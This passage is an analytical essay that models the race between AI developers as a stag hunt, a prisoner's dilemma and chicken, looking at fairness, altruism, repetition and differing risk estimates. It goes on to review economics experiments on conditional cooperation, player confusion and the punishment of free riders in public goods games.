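If B keeps up safety, A gets 3 by keeping it up too and 5 − 5β by cutting it. Mutual safety is therefore a Nash equilibrium when β is at least 0.4. But if B cuts safety, A gets 1 by cutting it too and −5α by keeping it up, so A cuts it however fair-minded A is. Mutual cutting therefore remains an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt when β is above 0.4.

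Both players have to be fair-minded for this to work. If B's β is below 0.4, B cuts safety whatever A does, and A's best reply is to cut it too. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that about 40% of people have a β above 0.5, so two people paired at random would both be that fair-minded only 16% of the time. They also show that, under some conditions, a single selfish player can stop everyone in a larger group from contributing to a public good, even if all the others care a lot about equality.

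Two fair-minded players also need to trust each other. If α is 1 and β is 0.6, A should keep up safety only if A is more than 86% sure that B will. If α is 4, as Fehr and Schmidt think it is for about one person in ten, A has to be more than 95% sure. So a strong dislike of being cheated makes cooperation harder here, although it can help when players are able to punish each other.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose A chooses first and B, who is fair-minded, sees A's choice before responding. B will match it, so A gets 3 by keeping up safety and 1 by cutting it. A will then keep up safety even if A is completely selfish.

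An altruist, by contrast, adds to their own payoff a fraction, *w*, of the other player's. If B keeps up safety, A gets 3 + 3*w* by doing the same and 5 by cutting it, so A cooperates only if *w* is above 2/3. If B cuts safety, A gets 5*w* by keeping it up and 1 + *w* by cutting it, so A cooperates if *w* is above 1/4.

An altruist with a *w* between those two values does the opposite of what the other player does. This makes the game "chicken", named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In both stable outcomes, one developer cuts safety and the other accepts this without cutting its own. Trust no longer matters when *w* is above 2/3.

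Fairness and altruism can lead to different choices because a fair-minded player cares about the gap between the two payoffs, while an altruist values every point the rival gets. When B cuts safety, A can give up 1 point to raise B's payoff from 1 to 5. An altruist may accept that, but a fair-minded player would not, because it would leave B 5 points ahead. When B keeps up safety, A can gain 2 points by cutting it, which takes 3 points from B and opens a gap of 5. A β of 0.4 is therefore enough to stop a fair-minded player from cutting safety, while an altruist needs a *w* of 2/3.

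Concern for a rival slows some races in the formal models. In the Armstrong model, a team that gave weight *w* to a rival's payoff would have an enmity of 1 − *w* instead of 1. But in Tan's model, the catastrophe still cancels out, and a player who gave the rival's payoff any weight less than it gave its own would deploy at the same point as a selfish one.

### Selfish players who meet again

Selfish players can also cooperate if they play more than once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then treats the race as a series of such encounters.

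To see what repetition does, go back to the original payoffs and to players who care only about their own. After each round there is a probability δ (delta) that they will play another. Each keeps up safety until the other cuts it, and from then on cuts it for ever. If both always keep up safety, each can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who cuts safety now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

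5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping up safety is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the chance of another round is 90%, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. If the chance is 20%, cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25. So when another round is likely enough, players can cooperate without liking each other or caring about fairness. They must expect cooperation, though, because cutting safety in every round is also an equilibrium.

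A "round" here is the time it takes to notice that a rival has cheated and to respond. Suppose there is an even chance that the race will end within a year. If it takes a year to catch a cheat, δ is 0.5 and cooperation only just holds. If it takes a month, δ is about 0.94. Quick detection can therefore sustain much of the cooperation that would otherwise depend on goodwill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes this kind of measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, which Amodei calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

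A threat must also be one that a company would carry out. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops its training runs and resumes them if the others don't follow. But Irving doubts that companies can easily keep conditional promises. To keep one, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have responded, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

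The larger difficulty is that an AI race may end with a winner. The threat works because a cheat has to live with the consequences, but a developer that wins outright by cheating escapes them. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a developer that is alone in cutting safety has some chance of winning at once, after which it collects 5 in every later round and its rival can do nothing. Cheating is then worth 14 plus 36 times that chance, which is more than the 30 from cooperating once the chance is above 44%.

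If the players know which round is the last, cooperation fails in every round. Neither can be punished later for cutting safety in the last round, so both cut it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they cut safety then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about a finishing line. Aschenbrenner wrote that any arms control agreement near superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be very unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. The writer Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. Ash thinks building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to strike back.

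Both writers assume that a lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts suggest that turning a lead into dominance might take years. If so, the loser would have time to respond, and the threat would keep some of its force.

### When pausing is the best reply to a pause

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development, and said that competition kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but slowing down alone is a bad idea in a stag hunt too. The difference is that if everybody else slowed down, a developer would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

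Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the race could be a stag hunt. In Grace's example, a side loses 1 by building AI. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each side loses 10. Otherwise, a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if both hold back. If the other side builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2025) and Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) reach a similar conclusion about states.

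A more general version appeared in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses three quantities:

- *W* is the value of winning with an AI that stays under control. Losing to such an AI is worth −*W*.
- *D* is the value of a disaster in which the winner loses control. It is negative and the same for both sides.
- *q* is the probability of that disaster if anybody builds.

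If both sides pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. Pausing is the better reply to a pause when this is below 0, that is, when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash claimed that restraint makes sense only if the risk is well above 50%, but the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks disaster is no worse than winning is good.

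Building is still the better reply to a rival that builds. When both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel out and each side expects −*q*|*D*|. A side that pauses while the other builds expects −(1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, which is worse. With *W* at 10, *D* at −90 and a 20% risk, the payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
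| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

None of this requires concern for anyone else. If *D* were the leader's own death and *W* the leader's own power, the leader would still want to pause if the rival did.

A risk above the threshold doesn't make a pause likely, however. With these numbers, A should pause only if it is more than 44% sure that B will. If the risk is 11%, just above the threshold, A has to be about 90% sure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the trust a player needs does. If losing to a rival were worth −50 instead of −10, A would have to be 71% sure at a 20% risk. Fear of a rival's victory can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can lead the players to race as they would in one.

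The result also depends on the assumption that a lone builder is as likely to cause a disaster as two builders in a hurry. A developer without a competitor could take its time. If that cut the risk from 20% to 5%, building alone would be worth 5, and a mutual pause would no longer be stable. The game would become chicken, because each side would also rather let a careful rival build alone than join a dangerous race.

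The players may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%. By B's estimate, building is the better choice whatever A does, so B builds. A was willing to pause but now builds too, so one optimist can start a race just as one selfish player can.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that most of the people in charge take the danger seriously enough to prefer a mutual pause. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Someone who put the risk at 2% could say either of those last two things, and whether they would pause depends on how much worse they think a disaster would be than losing the race.

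Verification is a separate problem. Players in a stag hunt don't need anyone to enforce an agreement, but each must be able to tell that the other is keeping it. A government that couldn't see into a rival's data centres might build out of caution, even if it was sure both sides would prefer to pause.

Finally, winning may be worth more than it looks. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that for an individual leader, building superintelligence soon could mean living for a very long time instead of dying of old age. Grace had noticed the same motive in 2022, pointing out that a delay does later generations little harm, but people alive now could die before the cure arrives. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

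A cure would benefit both sides, whoever built the AI. If it adds 80 to each side's payoff when the AI stays under control, the threshold for pausing rises from 10% to 50%. Below a risk of about 47%, both sides would prefer a race to a mutual pause, so they would face no dilemma. The people with reason to object would be those outside the race who share the danger but would rather wait.

### Racing from good motives

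Developers who want nothing for themselves can still end up racing. Suppose that A and B care only about the world, and agree that a safe AI would be worth 10 to it and a disaster −90, whoever built the AI. They disagree only about competence. A thinks there is an 8% chance that its own AI would cause a disaster and a 24% chance that B's would. B thinks the reverse. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. These are A's estimates of what each outcome is worth to the world:

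| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −14 |
| A builds | 2 | −6 |

A does better by building in either column. B's table is the same with the names exchanged, so B builds too. Both would prefer that nobody built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, even though A and B are perfect altruists with the same values.

A and B can't both be right about who is more careful. If the risk is really 16% for each, both pausing would leave the world better off by 6. More altruism wouldn't help, since they are already entirely unselfish. More fear of disaster would help only partly. If both valued a disaster at −180, the game would become a stag hunt, but A would still pause only if it were about 75% sure that B would too.

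Grace described the same reasoning in a 2023 *Time* article, using the example of a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint and reasons, "I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

Developers do give reasons of this kind. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could make AI less dangerous overall. Amodei calls the approach a "race to the top", in which the company sets an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But the example works better when the company is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the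 field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The claim matters because the case for building depends on the builder's own AI posing a low risk. In the table above, if A raised its estimate of the risk from its own AI from 8% to 12%, A would no longer want to build while B paused. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whom Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

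Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that each American company believes it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio rejects this argument, saying that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. He also admits that for years he believed whatever let him continue work he enjoyed. A developer may likewise sincerely believe that it is the most careful, but partly because the belief is convenient.

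This makes motives very hard for outsiders to judge. Karpf (2026) grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people are too quick to assume that if companies are racing, racing must be in their interest. Grace imagines cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The hurry shows what the cities believe about the horses, but they could be wrong. Grace especially objects when developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people or giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

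A developer may do better not to race even if it is right that its rival has worse values. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace describes the usual argument for racing, which is that the other side's values are probably worse, so even a small chance of controlling the future is worth fighting for. Grace answers that any humans with that much intelligence to help them might arrive at similarly good futures, then tests the disagreement with a simple model. In the model, the rival puts all its effort into speed and is a little more likely to misuse a victory. A developer that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival's AI. If an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the developer still does best by its own values by putting all its effort into safety and letting the rival win.

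## How selfish are people in cooperation experiments?

In cooperation experiments, most people give up some money to benefit strangers, but few do so regardless of what the strangers do. Researchers can mistake conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, for free riders, because conditional cooperators contribute just as little when they expect nothing from the others.

### An answer for every case

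Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to take expectations out of the decision. Forty-four students at the University of Zurich played the public goods game once, with the usual groups of four and 20 tokens each. After correctly answering ten questions about the payoffs, each student made two decisions:

1. An unconditional contribution, made without knowing what the others would give.
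2. A contribution table with 21 entries. For each average that the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, the student wrote down how much to give in return.

A die roll then picked one member of each group. The other three gave their unconditional contributions, and the chosen member gave the amount they had written in their table next to the average of those three. For example, if the three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and the fourth had written 5 next to an average of 6, the project received 23 tokens. Either decision could cost students real money, so they had a reason to take both seriously. They played anonymously and only once, so they had no reputation to protect. A selfish student who understood the game would write 0 in all 21 places.

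Thirteen students (30%) did exactly that. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators. Another six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias. Only four matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the entries in conditional cooperators' tables were higher than what the others had given.

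### How many people are conditional cooperators?

Later experiments found broadly similar results. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while hardly anyone gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. But researchers had not always used the same criteria to sort people into types, so Thöni and Volk proposed new ones.

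The results depend heavily on the criteria used to classify people. In *Conditional cooperation*, Eichenseer and Moser (2019) applied Thöni and Volk's rules to 232 Americans recruited online and classified 79% as conditional cooperators and only 14% as free riders. A second method grouped the same Americans by the similarity of their contribution tables. About 40% matched others' contributions roughly one for one, 39% gave more when others did but by a smaller amount, and 19% gave little or nothing.

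| Experiment | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, Zurich | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| A later Zurich experiment, described below | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* | 282 | 44% | 25% |
| Eichenseer and Moser, United States | 232 | 79% | 14% |

On average, participants look more selfish than the shares of conditional cooperators suggest. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, participants gave an average of 1 token if the others gave nothing, 6.2 if the others gave 10, and only 10 of their own 20 if the others gave all 20.

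### Why contributions fall

In public goods games played over several rounds, contributions usually start at around half of the maximum and then decline. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students fill in contribution tables and also play ten rounds in groups that changed every round. In each round, the students guessed what the others would contribute and earned a small bonus for accurate guesses.

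Contributions averaged about 8 tokens in the first round and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round. One possible reason was that people simply grew more pessimistic. But the students revised their guesses in a fairly sober way:

new guess = 0.12 + 0.57 × old guess + 0.42 × what the others just gave.

Someone who expected others to give 8 tokens and saw them give 4 would expect about 6.3 in the next round. If everyone gave as much as they expected others to give, contributions would stay close to 8 for all ten rounds. The decline therefore began because people gave less than they expected from others, not because they were pessimistic. These lower contributions then reduced everyone's expectations for the next round.

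In an invented example, each conditional cooperator in a group of four starts by giving 8 tokens, then responds to the average that the other three gave in the previous round. The table shows what each conditional cooperator gives.

| Round | Four who match fully | Three who match fully and a free rider | Four who give 75% of what others gave | Three who give 75% and a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
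| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Cooperation lasts only in a group where everyone fully matches the average contribution of the others. One free rider is enough to ruin it, because the other members then match an average that includes a zero. Cooperation also declines without any free riders if members give a quarter less than they received.

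The students in Zurich were further from full matching than this. According to their tables, the average student would give 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave on average. If everyone followed that rule and expected the others to give what they gave in the previous round, contributions would fall from 8 to 4.4, then to 2.8 and 2.1. The real decline was slower, partly because people revised their expectations gradually and partly because they gave more in the ten rounds than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter think some of them may have been trying to keep the others' expectations high.

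Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline in contributions but aren't needed for it. By the end, nearly everyone behaved like a free rider, although only 23% had indicated in their tables that they would contribute nothing regardless of what others gave. Someone who saw only the last rounds would greatly overestimate how selfish the players were.

### Are the cooperators just confused?

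Some researchers think that most of these players contribute because they misunderstand the game, not because they are conditional cooperators, and that contributions fall as players learn which choices earn them the most.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with unselfish motives comes from games against computers. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which can't benefit from a contribution. The players divided into the same types as in games with people, including apparent conditional cooperators who matched the computers' contributions. People who misunderstood how to make the most money also cooperated more. Passing the standard control questions did not guarantee that a player understood the game.

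The decline in contributions may be a sign of learning. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared the two explanations across 237 published games and found that learning from one's own earnings best explained how fast contributions fell.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin then tested this directly with 616 people at a Swiss university (*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, 2022). Everyone first played one round with computers that contributed at random. The researchers told them that nobody else would gain or lose by their decision, but 82% contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. They then played nine rounds in fixed groups of real people. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what the other members had given, some saw both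 and some saw nothing.

Contributions fell faster when players saw their earnings as well as the others' contributions, even though a player who understands the game can work out the earnings from the contributions. They fell from 49% to 18% in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only each other's contributions. At the end, 25% of the players knew that the most profitable contribution doesn't depend on what the others do. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 6% to make more than other people, 28% to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% to help the group.

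This is good evidence that many players learn the rules as they go, but weaker evidence that they don't respond to each other. Contributions fell 0.9 percentage points a round faster in groups that saw each other's contributions than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Besides, even by their own account, 40% of the players were not mainly out for themselves.

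Other researchers tried to remove the confusion to see whether cooperation would fall too. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. They report that this had no significant effect on players' contribution tables or on how much players gave over repeated rounds.

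Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players extra training and made them answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. They then asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had put in 30 units between them. Only 2.5% of players in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood. Players also contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types differed between the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that concern for others matters and confusion doesn't, and suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm.

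Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* with another figure from the same data. Wang and colleagues had also asked their players the 2016 question of whether the contribution that earns the most depends on what the others contribute. In the second experiment, 74% got it wrong, even after the training.

A player who fully understood the game would answer both questions correctly, but the questions test slightly different things. In the newer one, the others have already contributed, so the player only has to see that they earn more by keeping the money. People can also get the older one wrong because they think their own contribution could influence the others in the same round. A selfish person who believed this might well contribute, and Strømland and colleagues consider it a real misunderstanding. They also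 cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question like the newer one, though they too had passed a quiz beforehand.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training, so they couldn't show that the training made the difference. Players in Wang and colleagues' study also still gave a good deal to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024), Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but it doesn't show how much confusion there was in the old ones.

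### What is left after confusion

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure how much. Each player filled in four contribution tables, and each table left out one more reason for matching the others:

1. The other group members chose their own contributions, as in the original experiment.
2. The others' contributions copied those of people outside the group. The members hadn't chosen them, so matching couldn't be a reward for their kindness.
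3. A computer picked the others' contributions at random. Now there was no human example to follow either, but a player who disliked unequal earnings still had a reason to match.
4. Players responded to random numbers that had nothing to do with what anybody contributed. Only confusion was left, along with anchoring, the tendency to drift towards whatever number one has just seen.

All the players in all four cases were human, so nobody had to wonder where a computer's earnings went. If these influences simply add together, confusion and anchoring caused about two-thirds of the matching, dislike of inequality a quarter, following other people's example a tenth, and rewarding kindness almost none. In a second experiment, where different people filled in the first and last tables, confusion and anchoring accounted for 59% of the matching, or 45% among people who showed a strong understanding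 of the instructions.

So about half of the matching remains among people who understand the game. Most of what remains looks like the dislike of inequality that Fehr and Schmidt described. In a race, a developer who dislikes inequality reacts to who is ahead, regardless of the rival's intentions.

Eichenseer and Moser's 232 Americans also played a simpler game that leaves less room for mistakes, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each player can send or keep. If both send, each gets 20 points, and if both keep, each gets 10. If only one keeps, that player gets 30 and the other gets nothing. As second movers, people decided what to do if the first mover sent and if the first mover kept.

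In this game, 58% of second movers sent only if the first mover had sent, 34% always kept, 5% always sent, and 4% did the reverse of what the first mover did. When the first mover had sent, then, most second movers gave up 10 points to send too. They couldn't have been acting on trust or hoping for anything in return, because the first mover had already moved.

Simple altruism doesn't explain the choices of the 58% who sent only if their partner had. A second mover who added a fraction *w* of the partner's points to their own would send whenever *w* was above one half, whatever the partner had done, and so would be among the 5% who always sent. In *Conditional Cooperation*, Gächter (2007) similarly notes that many people's cooperation in public goods games depends on how others behave, whereas altruism and the "warm glow" of giving don't. Fehr and Schmidt's fair-minded players do fit the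 pattern, because they would return a partner's cooperation if β, their dislike of being ahead, was at least one-third, and would never send to someone who had kept.

Of the 78 people who always kept in this game, 44 had looked like conditional cooperators in the longer public goods game. By contrast, 93% of the conditional cooperators in this game were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game. Eichenseer and Moser suggest that the longer task may have confused some of the 44. If so, a third is a better estimate of the selfish share than 14%.

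These types aren't fixed traits, though. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, most second movers changed strategy when the payoffs changed. They returned cooperation more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the first mover more. A majority gave significant positive weight to the other player's earnings. A developer might likewise match a rival's restraint when it has little to gain by defecting, but stop when it has more to gain.

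### Cooperation out of self-interest

Selfish people can also cooperate when it earns them more. With the mix of second movers that Eichenseer and Moser found, a first mover earns 12.5 points on average by sending and 11.7 by keeping, so even a purely selfish one who knew those figures would do slightly better by cooperating. But if the share of conditional cooperators were ten percentage points lower and the selfish share ten points higher, sending would earn only 10.5, while keeping would still earn 11.7.

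The same motive is stronger when partners meet repeatedly. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many experiments on prisoner's dilemmas in which there might always be another round. People cooperated more when the chance of future rounds made cooperation an equilibrium for selfish players, but cooperation became common only when it was also worth the risk for someone unsure what the other player would do.

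In the safety game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer needs less confidence in its rival to cooperate when the game is likely to last longer. Suppose the developer is choosing between always cutting safety and maintaining it until the rival cuts it, and expects the rival to do one or the other. If the chance of another round is 50%, cooperation is just possible in equilibrium, but the developer has to be certain that the rival will cooperate. If the chance of another round is 60%, a 50% chance that the rival will cooperate is enough. At 90%, the developer needs only a 6% chance.

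In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested whether more generous people cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They measured generosity with a dictator game, where one person divides some money and the other must accept the result. More generous people cooperated more when cooperation was not an equilibrium, meaning that selfish players had no reason to cooperate. When it was an equilibrium, generosity did not predict who cooperated. Dreber and colleagues conclude that most cooperation in repeated games comes from people looking after their own long-term earnings.

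Generosity matters more among strangers who deal with each other once. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, studied 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one game, a person could send money to an anonymous stranger from the same country. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to return. People sent 60% of their money on average. How much they expected to get back mattered, but the best predictor of what they sent was how much they gave in a dictator game, which explained only 13% of the differences between people.

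### Outside the student laboratory

Volunteers in university laboratories are mostly young and well educated, and they know that someone is studying them. Their background seems to matter little in one-off public goods games. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) compared British adults from the general public with Austrian students. People gave between 40% and 50% of their money on average, whether they played online or in a laboratory, and the British adults gave about as much as the students.

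In another part of their experiment, Struwe and colleagues doubled the return on each contributed token, from 0.4 to 0.8. The giver then lost 0.2 per token instead of 0.6, and the group received 3.2 instead of 1.6. Contributions hardly changed, which the researchers had not expected. In experiments with repeated rounds, comparable increases had raised first-round contributions by 17 to 30 percentage points. Cooperation in one-off prisoner's dilemmas also responds to such changes.

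If players had carefully weighed their own earnings against other people's, they probably wouldn't have ignored a cost that fell by two-thirds. Many players facing a single unfamiliar decision may instead follow a rough rule, such as giving about half. If so, we can tell from their contributions that they aren't strictly selfish, but not how much they would sacrifice if cooperation became expensive.

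In *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, villagers in Namibia played a public goods game in which the experimenter doubled all contributions and shared them equally. Some sat with the other members of their group, while others never learned who the members were. Individual contributions stayed secret in both cases, but people gave less when they knew who was in their group. The heads of AI companies know each other well, so this result is some reason not to assume that acquaintance will help them cooperate.

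Katuščák and Miklánek cite several field studies of real donations in which people gave more when others had given more, or when they believed others were giving more. The studies don't settle why. Donors may care about fairness, or they may take other people's gifts as a hint about how much is normal or whether the cause deserves money.

### When the stakes are higher

Most of these experiments involve very little money. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, a player's 20 units were worth half a Swiss franc. Giving them all away cost the player 0.30 francs a round, after counting the player's own share of what the project paid out. In Eichenseer and Moser's game, the second movers who returned cooperation gave up 50 cents. Kovacs and colleagues' participants could earn up to about $40, but earned about 12 units of their currency on average.

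Burton-Chellew and Guérin note that studies with larger stakes have generally found little effect, and cite three. So people probably don't cooperate only because the sums are trivial. But experimenters can at most offer sums that are large to the volunteers, while an AI company that delays a model may lose billions of dollars in sales or its place at the front of the field.

How far the results extend to such sums depends on how people's concern for others changes with the stakes. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, discomfort at being ahead grows in proportion to the gap. For someone with a β of 0.5 playing the safety game with a cooperative partner, cooperating is worth 3 points and cheating is worth 2.5 after subtracting this discomfort. The theory therefore predicts that they will cooperate whether a point is worth one dollar or one million.

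The guilt people feel about cheating a partner may not grow with the stakes. Suppose that cheating feels as bad to someone as losing $10. That person would cooperate when cheating brings in an extra $2, but cheat when it brings in an extra $2,000. Experiments in which both players risk a few dollars can't distinguish this person from someone whose guilt grows with the stakes.

The harm would also be larger in an AI race. Someone who wouldn't give up a billion dollars to spare a rival company a loss might give it up to prevent a disaster that could kill a great many people. A public goods game can't measure that concern, because free riding only keeps three other players from gaining a few francs.

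## Does punishing free riders sustain cooperation?

In the ordinary public goods game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts everyone who contributed. Cooperation often lasts longer when players can fine the free rider directly. But fines destroy money, so a group that uses them can contribute more and still end up poorer than a group without them.

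### Fining a free rider

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000) had 112 students play the usual game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Some students played ten ordinary rounds and then ten rounds with a second stage, while others played them in the reverse order. In the second stage, students saw what each group member had contributed and could buy punishment points against any of them. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. The first two points against a player cost 1 token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

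Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If each of the three spends only 1 token to buy one point, the free rider loses 30% and finishes with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 the free rider would have earned by contributing everything.

Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, and others joined a new, randomly chosen group in every round. These were their average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

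| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Among students whose groups stayed the same, 82.5% contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it.

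Students who contributed less than the rest of their group received larger fines the further they fell short, and most then contributed more. In groups that stayed together, 89% of the fines on someone who had held back tokens were followed by a larger contribution from that person in the next round. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in their review *Punishment*, warn against crediting the fines for this, because the punished students had also just seen the others contribute more than they had, and a conditional cooperator would respond to that anyway. In several later experiments, receiving a fine had no further effect once researchers accounted for this.

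The threat of a fine seems to matter more than the fine itself. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped immediately, before anyone had been fined.

In the first round, groups that could punish free riders earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Groups that kept the same members began to earn more with punishment in the fourth round, and groups whose members changed did so in the ninth. By the last round, groups with punishment earned about 20% more if their members stayed the same and 10% more if their members changed.

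### Why would anyone pay to punish?

In a group that stays together, a selfish player might pay to punish a free rider early on so that the free rider contributes more later. That reason disappears in the last round and hardly exists for players who change groups every round, so a purely selfish player in either position would never pay to punish. If everybody were selfish and knew that the others were too, nobody would fear a fine, and the punishment stage would not change contributions.

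Students in changing groups still had a very small chance of meeting the same people again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions, with 48 students, in which nobody met anyone twice. These students punished in much the same way, even in the last round, and their contributions were not significantly lower. If a punished free rider then contributed more, the benefit went to strangers. Elster (2005) notes that this is why Fehr calls it "altruistic punishment".

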